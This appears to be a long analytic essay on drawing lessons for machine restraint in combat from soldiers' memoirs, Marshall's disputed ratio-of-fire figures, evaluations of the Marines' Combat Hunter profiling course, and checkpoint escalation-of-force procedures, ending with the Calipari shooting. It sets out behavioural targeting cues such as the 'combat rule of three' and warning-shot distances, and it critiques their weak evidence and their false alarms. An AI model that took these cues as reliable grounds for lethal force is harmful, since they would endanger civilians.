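A simulator can present aircraft that are hard to identify, but nobody dies in it. Soldiers who faced the real decision have often described it in letters, diaries and memoirs, or told it to someone who wrote it down. Many of these soldiers are dead, and a designer can learn from them only through these accounts.

Memoirs and letters have an advantage over interviews because often nobody asked for them. When the poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother in May 1917 about a German whom no one wanted to shoot, no researcher had steered him towards the subject. A letter written soon after the event also records the story before a unit can settle on a shared version. But nobody can ask Owen what would have made him fire. A reader has to judge the account by who wrote it, how long afterwards, for whom, and what the writer could safely admit.

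### Five soldiers who did not shoot

Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, collected five accounts by soldiers who could easily have killed an enemy and chose not to.

| Writer | Form of the account | What the enemy was doing | Reason the writer gives | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilfred Owen, First World War | Letter to his brother | Running towards the British, head down and arms out | He looked too funny | The British captured him |
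| Robert Graves, First World War | Memoir, about a decade later | Taking a bath | Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man | Graves gave the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him |
| George Orwell, Spanish Civil War | Essay, about five years later | Running while holding up his trousers | He was visibly a "fellow-creature" | Orwell did not fire |
| Raleigh Trevelyan, Second World War | Published diary | Wandering in the sunrise | He had forgotten the war, as the British had for a moment | Trevelyan told his man to scare him away |
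| Emilio Lussu, First World War | Memoir, about twenty years later | Lighting a cigarette | Killing a man on his own like that would be murder | Lussu and his corporal both refused to fire |

Lussu comes closest to stating a rule. He thought leading a hundred men against another hundred was fighting, but picking out one man who did not know he was in danger was murder. Walzer asks what else a sniper does. A machine that followed Lussu's distinction could take part in a battle but could never ambush anyone. Lussu also wrote that he knew it was his duty to fire, so he was not claiming that his army accepted the distinction.

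Graves avoided shooting the bathing soldier himself, but he had no rule against killing him. He handed the rifle to the sergeant, saying the sergeant was the better shot, and did not stay to watch. A machine that copied Graves would therefore pass the target to another machine.

Orwell gives two reasons for not shooting: he was a poor shot and would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards, and he held fire "partly because of that detail about the trousers." He may have mentioned his poor aim to excuse a sentimental decision, or the trousers to make a better story out of a shot that was not worth taking. Owen's case is also uncertain, because Walzer concedes that the men may have been waiting for an order.

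Walzer calls these refusals to shoot "more passionate than principled" and compares them to acts of kindness that go beyond duty. He seems right about Lussu in particular. Lussu had already taken aim when the Austrian officer lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and began to see the officer as a man like himself. The officer was still just as dangerous, so a program that tracked only the threat would have detected no change.

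Armies have occasionally turned this feeling into a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War barred troops from firing on sentries and outposts except to drive them back to their main force. Walzer explains that such limits have never lasted because the weaker side rejects them, since they favour the larger and better-equipped army. Under the rules he describes, all five enemies in these stories were lawful targets.

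Sparing them could also be dangerous. One of Trevelyan's sergeants said they should have killed the wandering German, because his friends would now learn where the British trenches were. The sniper team on the Afghan border lost its position in much the same way after letting the girl with the goats go home.

*Why Walzer, Still* quotes Walzer as preferring memoirs by the lower ranks, who he thinks make the hardest moral decisions. But his five witnesses are mostly junior officers, and several were professional writers. Two sergeants appear in their stories. One shot a bathing man after an officer handed him the job, and the other wanted a wandering man killed, but his officer disagreed. We know about both sergeants only through those officers. Memoirs like these leave out soldiers who shot a bathing man and thought nothing of it, because they had no story to tell.

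### Marshall's ratio of fire

Orwell wrote that this sort of thing happens all the time in wars, but five stories cannot show whether he was right. S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became a US Army historian in the Second World War, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only about 15% to 25% of American infantrymen in action fired their weapons. He said he had learned this by interviewing whole companies soon after they fought, a technique that *American Heritage* credits him with pioneering.

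Marshall thought most of the others held back because they had grown up in a society that forbids killing, and had absorbed the prohibition so deeply that they hardly noticed its effect. He said crews of weapons such as machine guns were an exception and fired reliably.

The book became very influential. According to Spiller (1988), a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, Marshall had told a friend by 1950 that the Army had accepted it as doctrine, "more or less". Marshall later reported that many more men fired in Korea and nearly all did in Vietnam. Writers usually give these figures as about 55% and 90%, but some descriptions of his findings are less precise, with "more than half" firing in Korea and "close to 100 percent" in Vietnam.

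Dave Grossman, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, built a theory on this sequence in his book *On Killing*. He argues that people naturally resist killing other people, and that the Army learned to overcome this resistance with realistic training, in which soldiers fire by reflex at man-shaped targets.

If Grossman is right, soldiers hold back from shooting people partly because of a reluctance they may not be aware of, so designers cannot rely on better interviews to capture it. A machine would have no such reluctance unless designers built in a substitute. Soldiers trained in the modern way would be poor models for that substitute, because their training was meant to remove the reluctance.

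### The case against the figures

Marshall's evidence is very weak. He sometimes claimed to have interviewed more than 600 companies, but Spiller pointed out that, by Marshall's own estimate of how long an interview took, this would have taken him until years after the war ended. Marshall also claimed to have filled about 800 notebooks. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, reports that researchers have found only a few of them and that Marshall's papers contain no statistical analysis.

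Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan described Marshall sitting in a bunker with about half a dozen tired enlisted men for an hour or two, asking what each had seen and done, and occasionally writing a few words on a steno pad. Brennan thought this worked very well for reconstructing a fight. But the subject of who had fired came up only incidentally, and when Brennan asked Marshall whether the percentages in the book could be supported, he was not sure he got a definite answer.

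Chambers concludes that the figure was "probably a guess". Brennan saw only two or three of these outings, in a different war from the one the figure describes, and was recalling them almost fifty years later. Still, the captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe also could not remember him asking who had fired.

In 1944 Marshall advised the Army's field historians to record each witness's full name and rank, but by 1953 he was promising anonymity. A man who had not fired had more reason to keep quiet about it when his name was recorded, although such silence would have made Marshall's figure for the share of men who fired too high rather than too low.

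Marshall's own memoir gives more reason for doubt. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, describes a passage about Marshall's first assignment as a combat historian, on Makin Island in 1943. Marshall saw nervous, inexperienced Americans shooting at anything that moved, but chose not to report it because he already believed that too little firing was the real problem.

Engen then looked for the non-firers Marshall described among Canadian soldiers, who fought the same enemy in the same theatres with similar equipment. In wartime questionnaires about battle experience, Canadian infantry officers who mentioned the amount of rifle fire typically complained that there was too much, and none complained that men were failing to shoot. British and Canadian technical teams also studied how more than a hundred rifle companies used their weapons in north-west Europe, and apparently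 found no sign that men were failing to fire.

Engen acknowledges that a lack of reports of soldiers not firing is not positive evidence that they fired. Canadian soldiers were also trained to hold their fire until the enemy was close, so officers may have been quicker to notice a man who fired too early than one who never fired. But if four in five riflemen had not been firing, it is hard to believe that so many people studying rifles would have missed it.

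The Vietnam figure has better support. In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the US 1st Cavalry Division, and he summarises the results in an article on HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. On average, the veterans estimated that 84% of men with individual weapons, and about 90% of those on weapons such as machine guns, fired in any given engagement. The veterans were recalling events from around twenty years earlier. Many might not want to admit that they had failed to fire, which is partly why Glenn asked about their comrades. He does not claim that the results apply to the Second World War.

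### What the figures would mean if they were true

Engen points out that even if Marshall was right that 20% of men fired in each action, he would have needed to interview the same companies repeatedly to know what this meant. If the same men fired every time, 80% never fired at all. If each man instead had an independent 20% chance of firing in each action, about 89% would have fired at least once after ten actions. The first pattern might suggest a deep resistance to killing, but the second would suggest that most men fired when they had a reason to.

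The rise between wars is also ambiguous. Jordan (2002) accepts Marshall's Korean figures but attributes the increase to changes in how the Army organised its infantry, including smaller squads with more automatic weapons, rather than to new training. For example, if only men with automatic weapons fired, a squad of twelve with three such weapons would have a firing rate of 25%. Cutting the squad to nine men and adding a fourth weapon would raise the rate to 44%, even if no soldier became more willing to kill.

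Engen thinks an inborn resistance to killing is extremely hard to prove, whereas historians have good evidence for most of the other reasons soldiers did not fire. Glenn's veterans mentioned many of these reasons. A man at the back of a column could not shoot without hitting his friends. Radio operators, medics and platoon leaders had other work. Rifles jammed. Patrols sent to gather information let the enemy walk past, and men guarding a perimeter at night threw grenades because a muzzle flash would have given away their position.

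Among the veterans who explained why a comrade had not fired, 80% gave fear as one of the causes, but they said it usually passed. Conscience was much rarer. One veteran remembered a medic, a conscientious objector, who said he would not fire even if the enemy was overrunning the platoon and his friends might die.

A soldier whose rifle jams is not showing restraint, because he could not have fired. One who holds his fire out of fear may appear restrained, but nobody would want a machine to copy his reasons. Even a deliberate decision can be hard to classify. One of Glenn's respondents complained that his platoon leader had "chickened out" by letting a large North Vietnamese force pass through an ambush. Glenn suggests this may have been good judgment by an experienced officer who knew his men were badly outnumbered.

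A ratio of fire can also classify restraint the wrong way round. Graves did not shoot at the bather, so he would count as a non-firer even though he arranged for the man's death. If Trevelyan's soldier scared the wandering German off with a shot, he would count as a firer. So would a soldier who shot one attacker and spared three people he was unsure about. To measure restraint, a researcher would have to count the people soldiers could have shot and, where they did not shoot, find out why.

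### The best defence of Marshall

Marshall's wartime assistant defended him in a letter in American Heritage, *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. The assistant was evidently John Westover, the captain who could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. But he thinks Marshall conducted perhaps a hundred interviews in that war, not hundreds, and was wrong to put a number on something he could not measure.

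But he says that Marshall was right not to ask soldiers directly whether they had fired, because they would have answered about as truthfully as schoolchildren do when a teacher asks whether they brushed their teeth. Interviewers had to infer the answer from the whole story. Westover had fought in Africa and Italy, often used the interview technique, and also came to believe that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive.

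This is a reasonable defence of Marshall as an observer. What two experienced people noticed may well have been true of some American units at some times, and Engen allows for this possibility. But the defence does not support the percentages. It also does not support Marshall's explanation or Grossman's, because a soldier can be unaggressive without objecting to killing.

Walzer's five witnesses give little support to either theory. As he notes, none of them was a habitual non-firer. They were willing to shoot other enemies and could say why they spared a particular one, whereas the men Marshall interviewed could rarely explain why they had not fired.

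### Testing a theory on two generals' memoirs

Researchers can also use memoirs to check theories developed in other ways. Athens (1992), in *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup D'oeil*, tried this at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. Coup d'oeil is a commander's ability to size up a situation at a glance. Athens, a Marine Corps major, wanted to know whether the recognition-primed decision model could explain this ability. In that model, experts recognise a situation as typical and consider one option at a time. Earlier military studies of the model had used peacetime training, so he turned to two memoirs of war, William Slim's on commanding British forces in Burma and Avraham Adan's on leading an Israeli armoured division in 1973.

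Slim's memoir describes a case of recognition during the retreat from Burma. He came to a bridge with a stated limit of six tons, where a brigade with thirteen-ton tanks had stopped. He asked who had built it and learned that a well-known British engineering firm had. In his experience, such firms allowed a safety margin of 100%, so he ordered the tanks across, and they made it. But that margin would raise the limit only to twelve tons, so the rule Slim gives does not quite justify his decision, and a machine programmed to follow it would not have crossed.

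Athens also found cases where a general imagined how a plan would turn out. Shortly before a glider assault, Slim saw a photograph of tree trunks blocking one of the landing sites, which suggested that the Japanese might know about the operation. He imagined that if he cancelled, the gliders would be on the airfield during an air raid, and no one would join the brigade already in the jungle. He let the operation go ahead.

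The evidence that the generals considered options one at a time is less convincing. Slim wrote that he and his staff usually worked out at least two possible plans, and more often three or four. Athens argues that he judged each on its merits without comparing them, because Slim describes rejecting one and then the next. But a writer has to present options in some order, even after weighing them together. One of Slim's final plans combined all three options he had considered.

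Athens acknowledges that he studied only two commanders, both with excellent reputations, and that they may not have mentioned every alternative. Slim himself wrote that a general who fought in a campaign is by no means the best person to write its history. Athens did not specify beforehand what kind of passage would count against the model, so his study illustrates the model more than it tests it.

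One of his findings matters for restraint, although he studied decisions about moving divisions, not about whether to shoot someone. Both generals came to each decision with fixed expectations about the enemy, which saved time but could be wrong. Slim assumed a new Japanese commander would have the same faults as the previous one, and later admitted this was partly wishful thinking. Adan did not believe the Arabs would observe an approaching ceasefire, and planned to go on fighting. A machine that learned from his memoir might come to expect bad faith from a whole people.

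### Admitting such sources into a specification

Designers can still use this material as a source of cases, but not of rules or numbers. A few guidelines for doing so follow from the examples above.

1. Record who wrote the account, when, for whom, and what he had reason to hide. Owen's letter to his brother and Lussu's memoir of twenty years later should not carry the same weight as evidence of what happened.
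2. Check the writer against someone else. Marshall wrote that in Korea the Army gave him a staff, a van, a helicopter and three sergeants. Brennan remembered a lieutenant, a jeep and sometimes a driver.
3. Keep what the writer saw and did apart from the reason he gives, since the reason may be an excuse or, like Slim's rule about bridges, may not be enough to explain the decision.
4. Do not derive any weight or threshold from a figure with no data behind it. Marshall's ratio fails this test.
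5. Put the case to living soldiers, including sergeants. A researcher can ask them whether they would shoot the bather, and what would change their minds, which nobody can now ask Graves.
6. Have someone with the authority to do so decide whether the machine should spare people it may lawfully attack. A moving story is a reason to consider this but cannot settle it.

Memoirs could also serve as training text for language models, which makes the labels in the first rule more important. A model tends to absorb whatever its training text repeats, and writers have repeated Marshall's claims for decades. The New York Times reported the challenge to his figures on its front page in 1989, but History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall* cites another newspaper that quoted him in 2003 on soldiers' fear of killing. Engen found a Canadian column repeating the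 claim about non-firing in 2011. Designers would need to remove or label such repetitions, or the model could give one man's guess the same weight as testimony from many witnesses.

Famous passages would also make poor test questions. If a model predicts that Orwell will not shoot the man holding up his trousers, it may only be reproducing the essay from its training text. Unpublished letters would make a fairer test if the designers kept them out of that text.

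## Testing elicited cues by teaching them: the Combat Hunter course

Researchers can no longer question Owen or Graves, but they can test what living experts tell them by teaching it to other people. Suppose a sergeant says he watches a stranger's hands. If recruits who learn to watch hands get better at telling attackers from passers-by, he has passed on a useful cue. If they don't improve, he may have made up the reason afterwards, or the instructor may have taught it badly.

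This only works if researchers can check the recruits' answers against something other than the sergeant's opinion, because recruits can learn a set of cues and do well in an exam on them even if the cues are useless. Researchers also need a second group that gets the same practice without the sergeant's advice, because people often improve just by taking a test twice. In 2007 the US Marine Corps started a course called Combat Hunter, and the evaluations of it and its successors come fairly close to this experiment.

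### Hunters, trackers and police officers

From 2005 to 2007 a sniper, or possibly a group, known as Juba attacked Americans in Baghdad and published videos of the shootings. One video, released in October 2006, included a claim of 645 kills. *Border Hunter Research Technical Report* (Fautua and Schatz, 2010) describes the Marine Corps' response. The Corps noticed that some Marines were better than others at detecting snipers and hidden bombs, looked into their backgrounds, and concluded that the best ones could read the landscape or the people in it. In January 2007 it gathered experts to teach this skill, and the first battalion took the Combat Hunter course that July. An instructor quoted in *Combat hunter tracks prey*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, said that insurgents had been hunting Marines down.

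The course has three parts. In observation, Marines learn to use binoculars, rifle sights and thermal imagers more effectively. In tracking, they follow footprints and other traces, and work out how many people made them, how long ago, and what those people were doing. In profiling, they watch people for signs that something is about to happen.

David Scott-Donelan, who had tracked guerrillas for the Rhodesian army, became the lead expert on tracking. Greg Williams, a former undercover police officer from Detroit, led the profiling. In a US Army Research Institute report, *Evaluation of the Advanced Situational Awareness Training Pilot Program*, Irvin, Bickley and Miller (2017) call profiling "far more art than science" and trace it to combat veterans, police officers and big-game hunters.

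The Combat Hunter course mostly teaches expertise in finding people. Instructors do teach "tactical patience", but they mean waiting until conditions favour the mission, which can include waiting for a better chance to kill.

### Baseline, anomaly, decision

The central method of profiling is "baseline + anomaly = decision". Observers first learn what is normal for a place, then look for departures from it, then act, preferably before an attack. Irvin and colleagues list six kinds of cue that instructors teach:

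- biometrics, such as sweating and blushing
- kinesics, or body language
- proxemics, the distances people keep from each other
- geographics, where people usually walk and gather
- atmospherics, the general sights, sounds and smells of a place
- heuristics, quick matches between what someone is doing and a familiar pattern, such as a sniper choosing a position

In the following invented example, a patrol has watched a market street for a week and returns on a cool morning.

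| What the patrol sees | What is normal | Threatening explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bread stall is shut at nine | It opens at seven | The baker has heard about an attack | The baker's father has died |
| Shoppers leave a wide gap around one man | They brush past each other | They know what he is about to do | He is the baker, and they are giving him room |
| He is flushed and sweating | Nobody else is | He is afraid | He has been crying |
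| He stands still and watches the road | Men there talk or work | He is waiting for a convoy | He is waiting for the coffin |

Williams taught a "combat rule of three", under which trainees who see three or more anomalies should "kill, capture or contact" the person. This man shows three anomalies, and the shut stall is a fourth.

The rule depends on several anomalies together being much more suspicious than one, which would be true if they were independent. If each appeared on one harmless morning in ten, three particular anomalies would appear together on only one harmless morning in a thousand. But these four are not independent, because a single funeral produces them all.

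Learning more cues also makes an observer more likely to reach three by chance. An observer who knows thirty independent cues, each with a 5% chance of appearing on a harmless morning, will see at least three of them on about 19% of harmless mornings.

The rule also doesn't specify which of the three actions to take, although killing the baker and speaking to him are very different decisions. Three anomalies do not amount to hostile intent. Instructors covered law and ethics separately. In the final exercise of one course, trainees had to explain which cues showed a target's intent before they could call in fire.

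### The Border Hunter study

In April 2010 Scott-Donelan and Williams taught Border Hunter, a twenty-day advanced version of Combat Hunter, at Fort Bliss in Texas. The 43 trainees were mostly soldiers and Border Patrol agents, with nine years' service on average. They spent ten days on tracking and ten on observation and profiling, partly in a mock Middle Eastern village made of shipping containers.

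U.S. Northern Command quoted David Fautua, the research coordinator, as saying that every student "raved" about the training. The researchers also tested what the students had learned.

On a written test of profiling terms and concepts, the average score rose from 32% to 84%. The average gain was very large, at about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. But the researchers wrote the test around the course, whose vocabulary few people would know beforehand. The gain shows that the instructors could teach their concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts help anyone spot an attacker.

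In another test, trainees wrote reports on three photographs. After the course, they gave fewer plain descriptions and more interpretations, and an intelligence analyst's average rating of the reports' usefulness rose from 3.5 to 5.6 out of 7. Fautua and Schatz do not say whether anyone checked that the interpretations were true.

One photograph shows a group of children outside a building, three of them holding their hands to their eyes like binoculars. Fautua and Schatz write that the children appear to be lookouts and that a boy chewing a pencil is their leader. They may be right, since the girl with the goats was also a lookout, but children also make this gesture when a stranger points a camera at them.

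A third test measured something closer to judgment. Trainees read six scenarios and rated several possible responses to each one. Their score was the sum of the squared differences between their ratings and the instructors', so a lower score meant closer agreement. In profiling, the average score fell from 65.2 to 61.5, a change of about 0.2 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. In tracking, it fell from 102.2 to 95.6, a statistically significant change of about 0.3 standard deviations.

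The profiling result does not show that the course failed. Trainees took the first test after several days in the classroom, so comparing it with the later test could only detect what they learned in the field exercises that followed. Some were also tired of tests by the end. Even a better result would have been hard to interpret, because answers were scored against the instructors' opinions.

Researchers who followed the trainees around the mock village rated them as getting better at combining cues and at tactical patience. A worse problem with these ratings is that twenty-two of the people playing villagers and insurgents were soldiers who had taken a short version of the profiling course from Williams's own team. They may have acted out the signs the trainees had learned to look for.

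The tracking exercises were a fairer test, because people leave footprints regardless of what theory they have been taught. Instructors laid the trails, so they knew where each one led, and a team that misread a trail could lose it. One team searched a rocky hillside for 45 minutes before finding its trail again. In the last tracking exercise, which was on the hardest ground, every team did well at finding its quarry in the time allowed.

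Border Hunter had no untrained comparison group. In a separate follow-up, researchers compared about 20 of the trainees' colleagues with a similar number of other personnel to see whether the lessons had spread. The colleagues improved moderately, but the improvement was mainly among Border Patrol agents, and a trainee was actively teaching some of them.

### Who vouches for the method

The researchers' task included packaging the course for wider use as well as evaluating it. US Joint Forces Command (2010) sponsored a manual based on the course. Arcadia Cognerati, a firm owned by one of the course's designers, has a copy on its website.

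Arcadia Cognerati's *The Science*, a page on the same website, calls the method "validated" and reports that trainees retained their knowledge after two months. That finding comes from twelve people, whose scores had fallen slightly. The page also cites 28 principles of psychology. Spiker and Johnston, who evaluated the profiling course in 2010, identified 28, but these covered both the course's content and how instructors taught it.

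Kobus and colleagues were more critical. They assessed a course for Combat Hunter trainers in 2009 and, according to Fautua and Schatz, found that the science behind the method was often missing, vague or wrong.

### The Army's version

The Army tried a very similar course, Advanced Situational Awareness Training (ASAT), and asked the Army Research Institute to evaluate it. Irvin and colleagues gave 261 soldiers a knowledge test, and the average score rose from about 9 to 13 out of 20.

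Soldiers with longer service tended to score lower on this test. Before the course, new officers, who had spent less than three months deployed on average, did better than sergeants who had spent more than two years. If the questions captured what soldiers learn in combat, the sergeants should have scored higher. The officers may just have been better at written tests.

Irvin and colleagues also tried a photograph test, the only one of their tests for which they report a control group. The trained soldiers did not improve relative to the controls, a comparable group who had not taken the course. The researchers dropped the test, partly for this reason and partly because the written answers were short and still pictures seemed unrealistic.

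The researchers replaced it with two video tests. Each had eight clips of police stops, shops or confrontations, and four of the clips led to violence. They cut the violent clips just before the violence began, then asked soldiers to pick the true statements from a list. Soldiers gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones, and they lost the most for seeing weapons or threats that were not there. The outcome of each clip did not depend on the theory being taught, unlike the instructors' opinions.

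A total of 175 soldiers took one test before the course and the other afterwards, with about half taking them in each order.

| | Test A, before | Test A, after | Test B, before | Test B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for correct choices | 40.5 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Points lost for wrong choices | 19.1 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| Overall score | 21.5 | 22.8 | 31.9 | 40.5 |

Trained soldiers scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher overall on test B. On test A, the difference was only about 0.1 and not statistically significant. They lost most of what they gained there from correct choices by making more wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for reporting things than a better ability to tell them apart.

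Irvin and colleagues conclude that the course did not make soldiers guess more, because the increase in wrong choices was not significant on either test. But penalties rose by about 11% on one test and 7% on the other, and a study of this size could miss a real increase. Soldiers may also have done better the second time because they knew the format. The researchers call the video results "somewhat equivocal".

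### False alarms

Combining right and wrong answers in one score is much better than counting detections alone, but it does not give a false-alarm rate, because a soldier could lose points for misreading a road barrier as well as for imagining a threat. Irvin and colleagues do not report how often soldiers expected violence in the four peaceful clips, which is the number that anyone who wants to build these cues into a weapon needs most. Border Hunter's knowledge, photograph and judgment tests could not provide it either.

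ASAT instructors taught the acronym MADE (mimicry, adoration, direction and entourage) for recognising an important enemy from the way other people treat him. These cues would probably cause false alarms, since a bridegroom could show all four. The instructors also taught that people about to tell the truth rub their foreheads because part of the brain heats up, which Irvin and colleagues call incorrect. The researchers compared the course with published work on nonverbal behaviour and found no overlap with most of it.

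The nearest large-scale evidence comes from American airports, where officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2010 that officers had picked out about 152,000 people for extra screening between 2004 and 2008, and that about 1,100 of them, less than 1%, were arrested. The GAO did not know whether any of those arrested was a terrorist. In 2013 it cited research showing that people detect deception from behaviour at about the rate of chance, or slightly better. By 2017 the TSA was using 36 indicators, and the GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

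Airport officers had a harder job in some ways, because they saw each passenger briefly, in a place where many people are anxious about missing a flight. A patrol can watch the same street for days. People may also suddenly leave a market because they know of a danger, while a passenger may blush just from being hot. The airport results are therefore much stronger evidence against the cues for stress and deception than against the cues from crowds and places. But mistakes on patrol can do more harm, since a wrongly suspected passenger usually lost some time, while the baker could be killed.

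### ShadowBox

A trainee can learn from experts without a list of their cues. Neil Hintze, a New York City fire officer, developed one way to do this in a 2008 thesis, and Gary Klein turned it into a training method called ShadowBox. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options and write down their reasons. Then they see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why.

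In the scenario with the sergeant by the canal and a man on a roof holding something long, the trainee might have to rank firing, shouting a warning, moving to cover and watching for longer. If he ranks the warning first and the panel ranks cover first, he reads that cover gives the patrol time to find out what the object is. In the next scenario he may think of cover himself, even if nobody has given him a rule about it.

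In 2016, Klein and Joseph Borders reported an evaluation that used scenarios about dealing with civilians, drawn from the research on soldiers known for calming people. After about half a day of training, Marines agreed with the experts' rankings more closely than an untrained group did, by more than a quarter. This study had the control group that Border Hunter lacked, but it shared the problem with the answer key, because choosing more like the experts is an improvement only if the experts choose well.

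If the panel chooses well, ShadowBox transfers some of the panel's judgment without anyone having to state it in full. The experts supply a ranking and a few reasons, and the trainee fills in the rest from what he already knows about people, roofs and rifles. A machine given the same rankings would have to get that background from somewhere else.

### Material for a machine

Some cues taught on these courses would be much easier to program than others. A camera can measure the gap a crowd leaves around someone, and instructors already teach the use of thermal imagers to find bombs under clothing. But ASAT also taught soldiers to recognise a "predatory look", which names a judgment without describing it. A human trainee or a program might learn to recognise the look from examples, but the examples would need reliable labels.

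Reliable labels are hard to get. A film crew recorded more than 120 hours of Border Hunter, and the organisers knew who was playing an insurgent in each scene. A program trained on that footage would learn how American soldiers and hired actors portray insurgents, partly by following instructions based on the theory itself. The Army Research Institute's clips showed real encounters, but they came from police work and shops in the Americas because the researchers could not find suitable combat footage of the moments before an attack. The design of these clips is still worth copying because each label records what happened next instead of what an expert thought, and half the scenes are harmless.

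Local custom also complicates the use of these cues. ASAT's instructors described them as universal across cultures and very hard to fake. Universality seems doubtful for a cue like how close two people stand when they talk, and it fits awkwardly with a method that begins by learning what is normal in one place. A machine might be good at that first step, since it could watch a street for months without the interruptions that boredom and the end of a tour cause for soldiers. But it would also learn to treat rare things as suspicious, including a journalist, a man with a limp or a funeral. People who live on the street could explain unusual events to a patrol, such as why the bread stall was shut.

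## Turning judgment into a checklist: escalation of force at Iraqi checkpoints

Soldiers at a checkpoint in Iraq had a few seconds to judge each car, whereas a patrol can spend a week learning what is normal on a street. Any car might hold a bomb, but almost all the drivers were people going about their day. The US military gave these soldiers a procedure called escalation of force, a graded sequence of warnings and other measures to use before lethal fire.

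### The road and the steps

Soldiers met cars at two main kinds of position: traffic control points, where they stopped and searched them, and blocking positions, where they let nobody through and searched nobody. A blocking position is meant to keep vehicles as far away as possible and make them turn round, according to a US Army investigation republished by the Italian blog Grillotalpa (2005). Driving slowly towards the soldiers in expectation of a search is therefore right at a traffic control point but wrong at a blocking position.

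A well-equipped checkpoint starts well ahead of the soldiers. Signs in Arabic, lit at night, give drivers instructions, and barriers slow the cars and steer them into a lane. Some soldiers search while a gunner watches the road. Units also chose distances at which soldiers would respond more forcefully to a car that kept coming.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects advice from units in the field, published an *Escalation of Force Handbook* in July 2007. The handbook describes a sequence that begins with signals such as flags, spotlights and lasers and may end in warning, disabling or deadly shots. Units taught their own versions. Troops in Kuwait learned "shout, show, shove, shoot, shoot", in which the first shot is a warning. A task force in Afghanistan replaced "shove" with "shock", which meant shining a spotlight or laser on a driver's windscreen to get his attention. Soldiers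 could skip steps if they faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury.

| Step | What soldiers do | How a harmless driver might miss or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and barriers | Tell drivers to slow down, stop or turn back | The sign is unlit, or he can't read |
| Lights | Shine a spotlight or laser at the car | The glare hides the soldiers behind it |
| Shouting and hand signals | Order him to stop | His windows are up, or he doesn't know the signal |
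| Showing the weapon | Aim at the car | He can't see it in the dark |
| Warning shot | Fire away from the car | He thinks someone is attacking him and speeds up |
| Disabling shot | Fire at the tyres or engine | The car rolls on, or the bullet hits a passenger |
| Lethal shot | Fire at the driver | |

Convoys had a harder time than fixed checkpoints because they had to keep other cars at a distance while moving. Many military vehicles had signs telling other drivers to stay back 100 metres. The signs didn't help with cars coming from the front or the side, and drivers in Baghdad traffic couldn't reliably obey them.

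### How long a driver has

Suppose soldiers fire a warning shot when a car is 100 metres away and shoot to kill if it comes within 50. The driver has 50 metres in which to react and stop. If he is travelling at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at a rate *a*, the distance he needs is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 25 metres before he brakes. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another 20 metres. He stops about 5 metres short of the line, but a driver who takes 2 seconds to react crosses it by about 3 metres.

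| Speed | Reacts in 1.5 seconds | Reacts in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | Stops 20 m short of the line | Stops 14 m short |
| 60 km/h | Stops 5 m short | Crosses by 3 m |
| 80 km/h | Crosses by 19 m | Crosses by 30 m |

Two seconds is not long for a driver to hear a bang, realise it concerns him and press the brake. On a wet or sandy road, where he might decelerate at only 4 m/s², even the driver who reacts faster would overshoot by about 10 metres at 60 km/h.

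When the slower driver reaches the line, he is already braking as the soldiers want. He has slowed to about 24 km/h and would stop in another 3 metres. A bomber who never braked would cross at 60 km/h and reach the soldiers three seconds later. A gunner who watches only the line will shoot both drivers, though he might have told them apart by watching how their cars were moving.

Moving the warning shot out to 150 metres gives a driver at 60 km/h three more seconds, so even one who took nearly five seconds to react would stop in time. This helps more than any improvement in the gunner's judgment, provided the street is straight enough and the driver notices a warning from that far away.

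### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the evening of 4 March 2005, Nicola Calipari, an Italian military intelligence officer, was taking the journalist Giuliana Sgrena to Baghdad airport. Insurgents had kidnapped her a month earlier, and he had just negotiated her release. US soldiers at a blocking position on a slip road to the airport highway fired on their car, killing Calipari and wounding Sgrena and the driver. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Clears Troops in Italian's Death*, Calipari had thrown himself in front of Sgrena.

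The soldiers were there to protect the US ambassador, John Negroponte, whose convoy was using the highway. The request for the roadblock came at about 7:15 p.m., and the soldiers expected to stay no more than 15 minutes. The convoy seems to have passed shortly after eight. Because of poor communications, nobody released the soldiers, and they were still there when Calipari's car arrived just before nine. The Los Angeles Times (2005) took these times from an uncensored copy of the Army's report.

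The US and Italian investigators disagreed about what happened next. The soldiers said that the car was speeding and the driver ignored repeated warnings. The US investigation put the car's speed at about 50 mph (80 km/h) and accepted that the soldiers had used a light and warning shots before firing at it. The Italian members of the inquiry would not endorse this account, and Italy published its own report on 2 May. The car's driver put his speed at 40 to 50 km/h and said that the shooting began almost as soon as the light came on. The Italian report blamed the lack of signs and the soldiers' stress and inexperience, but found no evidence that they had killed Calipari deliberately. It also criticized US troops for moving vehicles before anyone could record their positions, which made the dispute harder to settle.

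The car's speed is disputed. The distances at this position differed from those in the table above, but a faster car still needs more room to stop. If the car was doing 80 km/h, the gunner had more reason for alarm, but the driver had much less chance of obeying a warning. If it was doing 45 km/h, the driver could have stopped easily once he understood the warning, so it matters whether the soldiers gave him enough time.

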